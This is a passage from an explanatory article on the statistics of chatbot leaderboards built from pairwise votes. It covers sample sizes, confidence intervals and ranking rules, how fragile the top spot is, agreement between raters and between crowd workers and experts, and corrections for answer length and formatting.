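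The number of votes needed also depends on which models are paired. A vote between two equal models gives almost three times as much information about the gap between them as a vote between models where one wins 90% of the time, because the second result is easier to predict. Chiang and colleagues drew pairs at random but gave higher probability to pairs where another vote would reduce uncertainty more. In a simulation using scores from 213,576 real votes, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a set precision, while purely random pairing needed 6,800. Estimating the scores themselves took only 5% fewer votes, probably because fitting the scores already combines information across pairs.

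### Why one person's votes count for less

This arithmetic assumes independent votes, and votes from the same person are not independent. The effect depends on the correlation between votes from the same person, ρ, which is 0 if they are no more alike than anyone else's and 1 if they are always the same. A standard formula that Lee also uses gives the number of independent votes that n such votes are worth:

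worth of n votes from one person = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a modest ρ of 0.05, 100 votes from one user are worth 17 independent votes, and 2,400 are worth just under 20. No number of votes from that user would be worth more than 20. If 800 users cast three votes each, their 2,400 votes are worth about 2,200 independent votes.

Lee found no loss of precision from correlation between votes on the same Arena prompt, which is unsurprising because prompts hardly ever recur. This doesn't rule out correlation between votes from the same person. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that the results of individual pairs in the 2023–2024 votes varied around the Bradley–Terry predictions with 1.71 times the variance expected from independent votes. In a smaller set from 2025, the figure was 1.13. Repeat voters are one possible cause, along with changes over time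 and errors in the Bradley–Terry formula. If dependence between votes is the cause, the true margins of error for the 2023–2024 votes are about 30% wider than the usual calculation suggests.

### Confidence intervals and ranks

A leaderboard shows the uncertainty of a score as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true score 95% of the time. One such method is the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores each time. After hundreds of rounds, the middle 95% of a model's scores is its interval. To account for people who vote more than once, the program has to draw voters, each with all their votes, instead of single votes.

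Chiang and colleagues preferred a formula that allows for errors in the Bradley–Terry model and gave narrower intervals with large samples. In their simulations, the intervals contained the true scores about as often as they should. The company, then called LMArena, also replaced the bootstrap with a formula in its published ranking program, partly for speed.

For a model facing opponents of similar strength whose scores are already well known, the margin of error is roughly ±680/√n points, where n is the model's number of decisive votes. Arena's policy requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, which would give a margin of about ±22 points even if every vote were decisive. The text leaderboard's average of 43,000 comparisons per model would give about ±3 points. A new model's position can therefore change a good deal in its first weeks even if the model stays the same.

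More votes narrow the intervals, but votes from a new source can also change what a score measures. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that on May 12, 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats with one model. It turns 10% of these chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. These chats brought longer and harder prompts. Voters also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the formula for each of these two advantages, much as it does for length and formatting, so that they don't raise a model's score.

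Close scores don't justify a strict order, and sites have handled this in different ways. Under the rule that Chiang and colleagues used, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own. Models with overlapping intervals could therefore share a rank. Arena has since given each model its own rank by score, and beside it a "rank spread" from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. Here is how both rules treat three invented models with margins of 5 points:

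| Model | Score | Interval | Shared rank (old rule) | Rank and spread (new rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,500 | 1,495–1,505 | 1 | 1 (1 to 2) |
| Y | 1,494 | 1,489–1,499 | 1 | 2 (1 to 3) |
| Z | 1,488 | 1,483–1,493 | 2 | 3 (2 to 3) |

Arena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. That makes X and Z tied, because both could be second, even though X's entire interval lies above Z's. Checking whether score intervals overlap is also too cautious. If two scores each have a margin of error of 5 points, their intervals overlap whenever the gap between the scores is less than 10 points. But if the errors are independent, the margin of error for the gap is about 7 points, so a gap of 8 is significant. It is better to compare two models by calculating an interval for the gap between their scores.

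### How many raters it takes to settle an order

A ranking can settle before the scores are precise. Evidence comes from speech synthesis, where researchers also compare systems in pairs. For *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 120,000 comparisons of seven programs that read text aloud in ten Indian languages. The 1,915 raters were native speakers who had passed a listening test and received training. For each comparison, a rater heard two anonymous recordings of the same sentence and chose one, or answered that both were good or both were bad.

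The researchers then checked how few raters would have produced nearly the same ranking as the full set, aiming for a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. About 100 raters were enough for seven systems, and about 200 for five. The scores were still imprecise with that many raters, with intervals averaging 21 points wide for seven systems and 17 for five. With 200 raters, they needed about 1,000 different sentences to reach the same correlation for five or seven systems.

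The target may explain why fewer systems need more raters. If two neighbours swap places in a list of seven, the rank correlation is still 0.96, which meets the target. In a list of five, the same swap lowers it to 0.90, which misses it. So a ranking of seven systems could count as stable with one such swap, while a ranking of five could not.

The systems' scores were also far apart, ranging from 806 to 1,129. The only close pair, at 1,056 and 1,051, shared second place even with all the votes counted. A chatbot leaderboard has many models within a few points of each other, and its visitors are untrained and write their own prompts. The speech study suggests that a few hundred careful raters can rank clearly different systems, but its figure of 100 to 200 isn't a rule for chatbots.

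### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to remove from a leaderboard to change the model in first place. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes.
2. Estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between a leading model and a challenger.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
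4. Fit the scores again without them and check whether the order has really changed.

The last step ensures that every change they report is real, but the shortcut can miss some sets of votes that matter only in combination. A leaderboard is therefore at least as fragile as the method shows, and possibly more fragile.

In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two changed which model ranked first. In both votes, a much weaker model had beaten GPT-4-0125-preview, one of the two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 at the top of the list. One person had asked how to build an installable Python package, and the other wanted ideas for programming projects to put on a CV. A surprising defeat affects a model's score more than an expected one. If the scores give a model a 90% chance of winning, removing a defeat raises its score almost twice as much as removing a defeat by an equal opponent. Even so, for a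 model with about 3,000 votes, removing two such defeats adds only around half a point, so the two leaders must have been almost level.

This result is weak evidence about the rest of the list. If a candidate wins an election by one vote, removing two of the winner's ballots changes the outcome, but the candidate in tenth place is no closer to winning. Huang and colleagues also found near-ties further down the list, where removing a single vote swapped the models in tenth and eleventh place. When they excluded all votes involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader. When they excluded the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63.

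Losing random votes is also much less likely to change the top model than losing selected ones. When the researchers removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 votes, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed on top in 97%. Confidence intervals describe random variation, so they can be correct even if removing a few selected votes could change the winner. They also make the ranking harder to change. Under the rule that allows shared ranks, changing the group of models in first place took 29 removals instead of two.

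The researchers ran the same test on other data:

| Data | Removals that changed the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| US professional basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Votes on websites built by models | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Men's professional tennis matches | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench is a set of 80 conversation tasks, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that it was so robust because the judges were skilled and the questions were carefully written. That may be right, but MT-bench compared only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, were probably much further apart than two versions of GPT-4. Either better judging or this larger gap could therefore explain the robustness. The basketball result suggests the gap is the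 reason, since nobody disputes who won a game, yet the top teams were so close that removing 17 results changed their order.

These results are a good reason not to care which model is first when two are within a point of each other. They also show where a few planted votes could do the most damage. They are not evidence that Arena's votes are random or that a 100-point lead is luck.

### Where one score per model fails

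More votes can't correct an error in the formula. The Bradley–Terry method assumes that a model's score predicts how it will do against any opponent. Bakshi and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing related models, such as two versions of the same chatbot, with unrelated ones.

Imagine two versions of a chatbot with the same friendly tone and the same weakness in poetry. Against an unrelated chatbot, these traits win some votes and lose others, depending on the prompt and the voter, and that brings the result closer to even. Between the two versions they cancel out. Voters are left with the few things that differ, so the better version should win more consistently than the scores predict. To measure this, the researchers added a multiplier, k, to the formula:

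chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−k × gap/400))

They set the multiplier k at 1 for unrelated models and fitted the scores and the other multipliers to 1.14 million decisive Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. The fitted k was 1.37 for two versions of the same model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 55% to 57%, or from 70% to 76%.

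Meta's Llama 3 is a good example because it has so many votes. The 70-billion-parameter version beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against the same other models implied only 60.3%. The direct votes put the larger version about 105 points ahead, while the indirect results put it 73 ahead. That difference is far larger than chance would produce with so many votes.

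The evidence is weaker than the number of votes suggests, because it includes only 17 pairs of versions and 49 pairs of sizes. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, which together differ significantly from the Bradley–Terry prediction, although each estimate is imprecise. Voters called more ties between related models, and when the researchers counted ties as half wins, as Arena does, the multipliers for 2023–2024 fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The cause of the pattern can't be determined from these votes. Similar answers may be easier to compare, or groups of voters may have different tastes.

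Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard. Scores in the 2023–2024 data moved by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, and no two versions or sizes of a model swapped places. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, for which the usual formula works well.

The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one, and by how much. Bakshi and colleagues simulated two ways of spending the same number of votes on that question. One put the two versions directly against each other. The other had the new version face unrelated models and then worked out its win rate against the old one from the scores. The table shows the typical error in the estimated win rate:

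| Decisive votes | Direct comparison | Through other opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 300 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 3,000 | 0.9 points | 2.7 points |

The error of the direct comparison keeps shrinking with more votes, while the other method stays about 2.5 percentage points off. The simulation assumes that the multipliers from the 2023–2024 votes are correct, so the exact figures could differ for newer models. But a direct comparison doesn't depend on the multipliers, so a few hundred votes between the old version and the new one are still a better guide to a release than thousands of votes against other models.

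## How often do people agree on which answer is better?

How often people agree on the better of two answers depends heavily on how researchers treat ties. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used Arena's method to compare AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. For 25 of the tasks, new raters looked at both agents' attempts and gave a total of 165 verdicts. Two raters gave the same verdict 57.6% of the time, or 83% with ties left out.

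### Three ways to measure agreement

Suppose two people judge the same 20 pairs of answers. In this table, the rows are the first person's verdicts and the columns are the second person's:

| | Second: A | Second: B | Second: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: A | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| First: B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| First: tie | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which both people gave the same verdict. Here that is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 pairs out of 20, or 60%.

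Some of those matches would happen by luck. Each person chose A in 45% of pairs, B in 30% and a tie in 25%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would still match in about a third of the pairs. Cohen's kappa measures how far two people get from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

chance agreement = 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.25² = 0.355

kappa = (0.60 − 0.355) / (1 − 0.355) = 0.38

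A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It puts all 40 verdicts into one pool (18 for A, 12 for B and 10 ties) and asks how often two verdicts drawn at random from the pool would differ, which is 66.2% of the time. The two people actually differed on 40% of pairs:

alpha = 1 − 0.40 / 0.662 = 0.40

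With two raters and complete data, alpha and kappa are usually close. Alpha also works when many raters each judge only some of the items, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. If a tie counts as halfway between A and B and the distances are squared, a disagreement between A and B weighs four times as much as one between A and a tie. Alpha then rises to 0.53, because most of the disagreements in the table involve a tie.

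Correcting for chance can make kappa very low when nearly all the verdicts are the same, even if people almost always agree. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of how language models use what they remember about a user's preferences, two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Their raw agreement was 99.5%, but their kappa was 0, because someone who accepted every pair without reading it would have matched the second checker just as often. A low kappa can therefore mean either that people disagree or that nearly all the items received the same verdict, which makes it hard to tell whether people agree for a reason or by chance.

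### Why ties change the figure so much

The two people in the example disagreed on eight pairs, but in six of those one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. They chose opposite winners only twice. If a researcher drops every pair that either person called a tie, 12 pairs remain and the two agree on ten of them. Raw agreement rises from 60% to 83%, and kappa from 0.38 to 0.66.

Real data can show the same pattern. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas instead of chatbot answers. Two people gave the same verdict on only 44% of comparisons, but they named opposite winners on only 10%. Anupam and colleagues conclude from their own figures that people differ mostly in how large a difference they need to see before naming a winner, and less in which agent they think did better.

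For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of paid raters read 175 pairs of conversations and judged which system the user would find more satisfying. *VisionArena* (2024) is a version of Arena for questions about images, and its creators had PhD students judge a sample of its battles. The table compares these studies with MT-bench, for which Zheng and colleagues had 58 judges:

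| Who judged what | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters on web tasks (Anupam and colleagues) | 57.6% | 83% |
| Graduate students on first answers in MT-bench (Zheng and colleagues) | 63% | 81% |
| Graduate students on second answers in MT-bench (Zheng and colleagues) | 67% | 82% |
| PhD students on answers about images (*VisionArena*) | 59% | 77% |
| Paid raters guessing what a user would prefer (*Persona-Guided LLM Agents*) | 47.4% | 65.1% |

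Part of the rise comes from having fewer verdicts to choose from. People choosing at random would agree a third of the time with three verdicts and half the time with two. On the first answers in MT-bench, agreement was about 45% of the way from chance to perfect when ties were included and 62% when they were excluded, so the higher baseline doesn't explain the whole rise.

Dropping ties also drops the hardest pairs, so the 83% for web tasks covers only pairs on which both raters saw a winner. If a site removed its tie button, voters would have to choose on the close pairs too, and their agreement would probably be between the two figures. A report of "over 80% agreement" therefore means little unless it also gives the number of ties.

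Ties don't always lower agreement. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared 100 pairs of reasoning paths, choosing one, "both are equally good" or "both are equally bad". They called ties in 41% to 53% of cases, yet all three gave the same verdict on 70 pairs, and their kappa was 0.71. People could work out the right answer in these comparisons. When a question has none, they have no shared rule for deciding that two answers are equal.

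### Arena's voters and the experts

Early on, Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, compared users' votes with experts' judgments on 160 battles, each between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students, who judged the same answers without seeing the models' names or the original vote. They were told to check facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

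| Who agreed with whom | Battles against Llama-2-13B | Battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute most disagreements between the experts to prompts without a correct answer. They attribute most of the remaining gap, between how often voters agreed with the experts and how often the experts agreed with each other, to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. There was almost no gap in the battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo, where the voters agreed with expert 2 more often than expert 1 did.

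These percentages look better than they are because voters and experts each preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 76% to 89% of battles. Two people who choose the same favourite that often will agree on 67% to 79% of battles even if they scatter their other votes at random. Against Llama-2-13B, the voters and expert 1 agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. The chance calculation assumes no ties, and the chance level would be lower if there were some. Even so, the validation is weak evidence that voters and experts prefer the other model in the same battles, but it is good evidence about the order of the models, because every judge put GPT-4-Turbo far ahead.

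*VisionArena* offers a better test, because its experts judged 516 battles spread evenly over all pairs of models. On a subset of 100 battles, with ties excluded, voters agreed with experts 72% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. Despite these disagreements, the experts' votes produced a ranking similar to the public one, with a correlation of 0.87.

### Two groups of raters, one ranking

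The most detailed comparison of individual verdicts with model rankings uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale, from answer A being much better to answer B being much better. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested whether it mattered which group a researcher hired.

Each group had only two people, so its overall view is often unclear. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowd workers and the experts still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs, and in the rest of the disagreements one group called a tie.

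Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum, since pairs on which each group is unanimous are probably easier than the rest. But the figure depends on how a researcher treats split groups. If a split counts as a tie, the same 265 or so reversals are 2.5% of all 10,461 pairs. If a rule picks a winner for every split group that had at least one vote for an answer, reversals reach 29.8%, though many of them come from the rule rather than the raters.

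Despite these disagreements, the verdicts of the experts and the crowd produced the same ranking of the six models. On MT-bench, the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited also ranked the six models in the same order, even though they gave different verdicts on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and picked opposite winners on 8.5%.

The rankings matched because most disagreements cancelled out. Suppose the crowd prefers model X on 50 pairs where the experts prefer Y, and the experts prefer X on 45 pairs where the crowd prefers Y. The groups disagree on 95 pairs, but X gets only five more wins from the crowd than from the experts, so the two rankings differ only if the models' totals were already close.

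### Would a longer list have changed?

Six models are few, and some of them were far apart. Jha estimated what would happen on a longer leaderboard:

1. Going from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.
2. Two neighbours swap places if one gains on the other by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' changes has a standard deviation of 2.6 points.
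3. The six win rates covered a span of about 20 points. Ten models spread evenly over that span would be 2.2 points apart.
4. With a gap of 2.2 points, each pair of neighbours has slightly less than a 20% chance of swapping. Ten models make nine such pairs, and the chance that none of them swaps is about 0.14.

The chance that at least one model changes rank is therefore 86%. For six evenly spaced models it is 28%, and for twenty it is 99.97%. Two of the real models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places, so the identical rankings involved some luck.

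The estimate assumes that the models are evenly spaced, that their changes are independent, and that the changes follow a normal distribution with the spread measured on six models. Real leaderboards have clusters of close models, which makes a swap more likely. Independence is harder to defend, because if crowd workers like a style that several models share, those models will rise together and neighbours in the same group will swap less often. Jha repeatedly drew new samples of items from the real data and found that a model moved in 28% of them, as the formula predicts. This supports the method for six models but doesn't test it for ten or twenty.

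A different pair of crowd workers would also have given somewhat different win rates. The estimate doesn't separate this chance variation from the effect of expertise, so it may overstate how much the choice between crowd workers and experts matters. "At least one model moves" also includes cases where only two nearly equal models trade places, a change that would often stay within Arena's rank spreads.

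The size of the disagreement matters more to anyone who uses single verdicts, such as a developer who checks a model judge's verdicts against human ones. All three model judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A judge's reported rate of agreement with humans, such as 80%, therefore depends partly on which humans the developer hired.

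### Taste, carelessness or equally good answers

Voters can disagree for several reasons, and each calls for a different response. If some voters are careless, a site should remove their votes. If people want different things, their conflicting votes are all correct, and the site should keep them. If the answers are equally good, the choice between them is arbitrary, and the site should report a tie.

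Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that raters disagree more because of taste than error. They studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a collection in which three to five people scored each answer for helpfulness. Raters clearly diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, one person thought the first answer was much better and another thought the second was.

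The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted what could have divided the raters. A pair could have more than one cause:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is much longer or more detailed | 38% | 44% |
| The request can mean different things | 20% | 22% |
| The answers have different layouts | 20% | 32% |
| The choice is a matter of literary or artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
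| An answer contains errors or breaks down | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that style, complexity or an unclear request influenced more than three quarters of the disagreements over which answer was better. One person, for instance, asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input, and both are reasonable readings of the request.

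The researchers' evidence shows how the answers differed, but not what the raters were thinking. A careless rater and a careful one may disagree about a long answer and a short one, and the researchers would then record length as the cause. The study makes it implausible that most disagreement is error, but it doesn't show how much comes from firm preferences and how much from people who could have chosen either answer.

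In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tried to rule out carelessness by recruiting four computer science students with a strong interest in language technology, giving them unlimited time and letting them ask for clarification. The students judged answers to open-ended questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" The researchers asked separately about the thesis, organization, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style to make the task clearer than a vote on Arena.

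The students hardly agreed. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, on five qualities for each of four pairs of models. The 20 results ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 and averaged 0.06, and five were below zero. Agreement was not reliably higher when one model was much stronger than the other. The study is small, and its questions are more open than most requests to a chatbot, so the figures don't apply to votes on code or arithmetic. But they show that conscientious people with clear instructions can agree barely more often than chance.

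### Why disagreement doesn't expose bad raters

Zhao and colleagues point out that, on open-ended questions, a site can't identify careless voters by looking for people who often disagree with everyone else. Two careful readers who have to choose between equally good answers will agree half the time, as often as two people who click at random, so a site that removed everyone below 60% agreement would remove both groups. On questions where taste is divided, it would mainly remove careful people whose taste is in the minority. High agreement doesn't prove care either, since people who only glance at the answers may all choose the one with the more attractive layout.

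Items with a known answer are a better test of raters. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two answers were, and included some identical pairs. Raters gave the identical pairs the highest possible score in 46 of 48 cases. An attentive person would have no reason to score them lower, so a lower score suggests the rater wasn't paying attention. The test catches people who don't read the answers, but not those who read them and judge hastily.

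Zhao and colleagues also suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree about which models are better on average. This needs many votes from each person, but by January 2024 Arena's voters had cast fewer than three each on average. The method could therefore work only for the most frequent voters.

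### Asking the same person twice

Asking people to judge the same pair of answers again can help separate firm preferences from arbitrary choices. Someone who prefers short answers should choose the short one both times, while someone with no clear preference will often switch.

Little research has tested how often people make the same choice when they compare the same two chatbot answers again. The closest evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on personal information about them and the other didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They chose the same answer again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 59% of the time when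 they had called it "slightly better", but with so few cases that difference could be chance.

Suppose a person leans towards one answer and picks it four times out of five. The chance that two of their verdicts match is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the same as in the study. Two different people who lean equally towards that answer would also agree only 68% of the time, so disagreement at that level doesn't require any difference in taste. The example is simplified, because real people are surer about some pairs than others, and ten participants are too few to establish a general rate.

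People seem more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. No similarity score changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. But one point could separate a slight preference from a tie, so consistency in similarity scores isn't directly comparable to consistency in preferences.

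People are also sometimes willing to change their verdict after seeing the case for a different one. In the MT-bench study, Zheng and colleagues showed judges GPT-4's reasoning when its verdict differed from theirs. The judges called the reasoning sensible in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some may have noticed a mistake, and others may not have had a strong preference.

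*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that people can have a poor memory of which answer they preferred. Fifty participants picked the better of two chatbot answers and then explained why. In 200 cases, the page asking for the explanation secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant chose a correct explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the incorrect answer that replaced it as "specific and accurate".

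Participants who missed the swap might still vote the same way if they saw both answers again. The page showed only one answer, so they had to spot the swap from memory, and some of their explanations matched their original choice. Even so, researchers should be careful with the reasons people give after a vote, because people will readily explain a choice they didn't make. Over longer periods, voters can also change their verdicts because their standards have risen, as Chen and colleagues found for "both are bad" votes.

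### Can outsiders stand in for the user?

Most of these studies used third-party raters because each conversation has only one user. Whether those raters can replace the user depends on how well they agree with one another and whether their shared judgment matches the user's.

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) studied agreement between outsiders in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* They collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations about which film to watch. Four to eight people rated each conversation, imagining themselves as the person looking for a film and scoring 18 qualities from one to five. Before the analysis, the researchers removed seven of the 124 raters for failing attention checks, failing to recognise a nonsensical conversation or working implausibly fast.

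The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the conversations, as opposed to strict or lenient raters and random noise. For a single rater, this share was 0.30 for satisfaction and accuracy, and only 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging makes the scores more dependable:

reliability of an average of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of one rating

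With about five raters per conversation, reliability rose to 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.41 for humanness. To reach 0.75, the level the researchers call good, a study would need seven raters per conversation for satisfaction and 22 for humanness.

Outsiders also had trouble telling the qualities apart. Their scores for satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system again rose and fell together, as if they had formed one general impression. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend asking fewer questions and averaging scores from several raters. The conversations they studied were between two people. They had no ratings from the original speakers, so they could measure how consistent outsiders' ratings were but not whether they were right.

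In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) used conversations in which workers had acted out an emotional situation with one of four chatbots and then rated the conversation. Three outsiders answered the same rating questions about each conversation. They agreed with one another very little, with alphas between 0.05 and 0.11, and their ratings correlated with the original worker's at 0.32.

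The averages for the chatbots matched much better, with a correlation of 0.97. But one chatbot far from the others can produce a correlation that high, and the outsiders' ratings clearly separated only one chatbot from the rest. When the researchers compared only the order of the averages, the correlation fell to 0.61, which was not statistically significant with so few averages. The workers who had held the conversations found differences that the outsiders missed.

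One reason is that outsiders pay attention to different things than users do. In *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017), people who had worked on a task with a chatbot judged how human it seemed by how well it cooperated. Outsiders who read the same conversations relied more on spelling, length and formality. Other differences are only a matter of degree. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), outsiders' ratings matched users' ratings far more often once the researchers merged "satisfied" with "highly satisfied". In the study of web tasks by Anupam and colleagues, the majority of new raters agreed with the original user on 63.2% of tasks, and on all the remaining tasks after the researchers removed ties. That perfect agreement covers at most 25 tasks, and the raters were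 judging finished work that anyone could inspect.

Outsiders also lack information that the user has. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, tested whether the user's next message could supply it. Workers rated 100 film recommendations on a scale of 0 to 100. Some saw only the request and the recommendation, while others also saw the user's next message. That message might reveal, for example, that the user had already seen a film that fit the request.

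When workers saw the user's next message, their median score for usefulness fell from 70 to 56. Their usefulness scores also moved closer to two experts' ratings of the user's satisfaction, with the correlation rising from 0.55 to 0.66. Relevance scores, which depend mostly on the request itself, changed little on average. The experts were outsiders too, so the higher correlation doesn't prove that the workers had come closer to what the user felt.

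Siro and colleagues also report, on weaker evidence, that the next message helped workers agree on unclear or complicated requests. Of the roughly 50 recommendations that workers disagreed on most without the message, 18 to 25, depending on the quality being rated, were in the less disputed half among workers who saw it. About half would have moved this way by chance if disagreement in the two groups were unrelated. Seeing the message changed what the workers judged, but it didn't generally make them agree more. Over all 100 recommendations, kappa fell from 0.70 to 0.57 for relevance and from 0.59 to 0.56 for usefulness.

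## How far do length, formatting and order sway the vote?

Users tend to vote for longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare an answer from the model they are talking to with one from another model, with both names hidden. The left answer won 20% of votes when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the right one, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

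These figures are correlations, and better models may simply write more. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) controls for this by holding the prompt, the model and the answer's position fixed. With those fixed, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, and the same increase in lists and headings with a rating 1.93 points higher. Later in the conversations, participants rated pairs of answers from the same model, so differences in ability between models can't explain those results. Longer answers were still rated higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation, though they may also have contained more useful information.

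Extra length seems to matter most when answers are short. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. A one-standard-deviation lead in length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% higher odds among longer ones.

### How style control works

In 2024, people asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on Arena and Anthropic's Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry regression:

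1. Count the tokens, headings, bold passages and lists in each answer.
2. For each feature, divide the difference between the answers by their sum: (A − B) / (A + B). A gap of 20 tokens then counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.
3. Rescale the results so that 1 means a difference of one standard deviation.
4. Fit the models' scores and one coefficient for each feature to all the votes at the same time.

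The equation predicts the logarithm of A's odds of winning:

log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headings + 0.019 × bold

LMSYS estimated coefficients for the effects of length, lists, headings and bold text on votes. One unit of log-odds equals about 174 points on Arena's scale, so a one-standard-deviation lead in length is worth 43 points. The same lead is worth 5 points for lists, 4 for headings and 3 for bold text.

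Suppose model A's answers are typically 600 tokens long and model B's 300, with the same formatting. The difference divided by the combined length is 300/900, or one third. Suppose also that one third is one standard deviation, and that A wins 60% of the votes between them. A's log-odds of winning are 0.405, which would put it 70 points ahead without style control. Style control assigns 0.249 of this to length, which leaves 0.156, or 27 points. The adjusted scores predict that A would win 54% of votes if both models wrote equally long answers.

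If A's answers were always twice as long as B's, votes between the two alone could not show how much of A's lead came from length. The regression estimates the length coefficient from variation across many battles. The coefficient is positive if models tend to do better than their scores predict when their answers are unusually long.

The length coefficient also varies between sites and tasks. The table includes two specialised sites. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses votes from the site of the same name, which compares models that can search the web. *SciArena* (2025) describes a site where researchers compare answers based on scientific papers. The last column shows how often the longer answer would win if the models were otherwise equal and the difference in length were one standard deviation.

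| Votes | Length coefficient | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Search Arena, all questions | 0.334 | 58% |
| Arena's questions about images | 0.27 | 57% |
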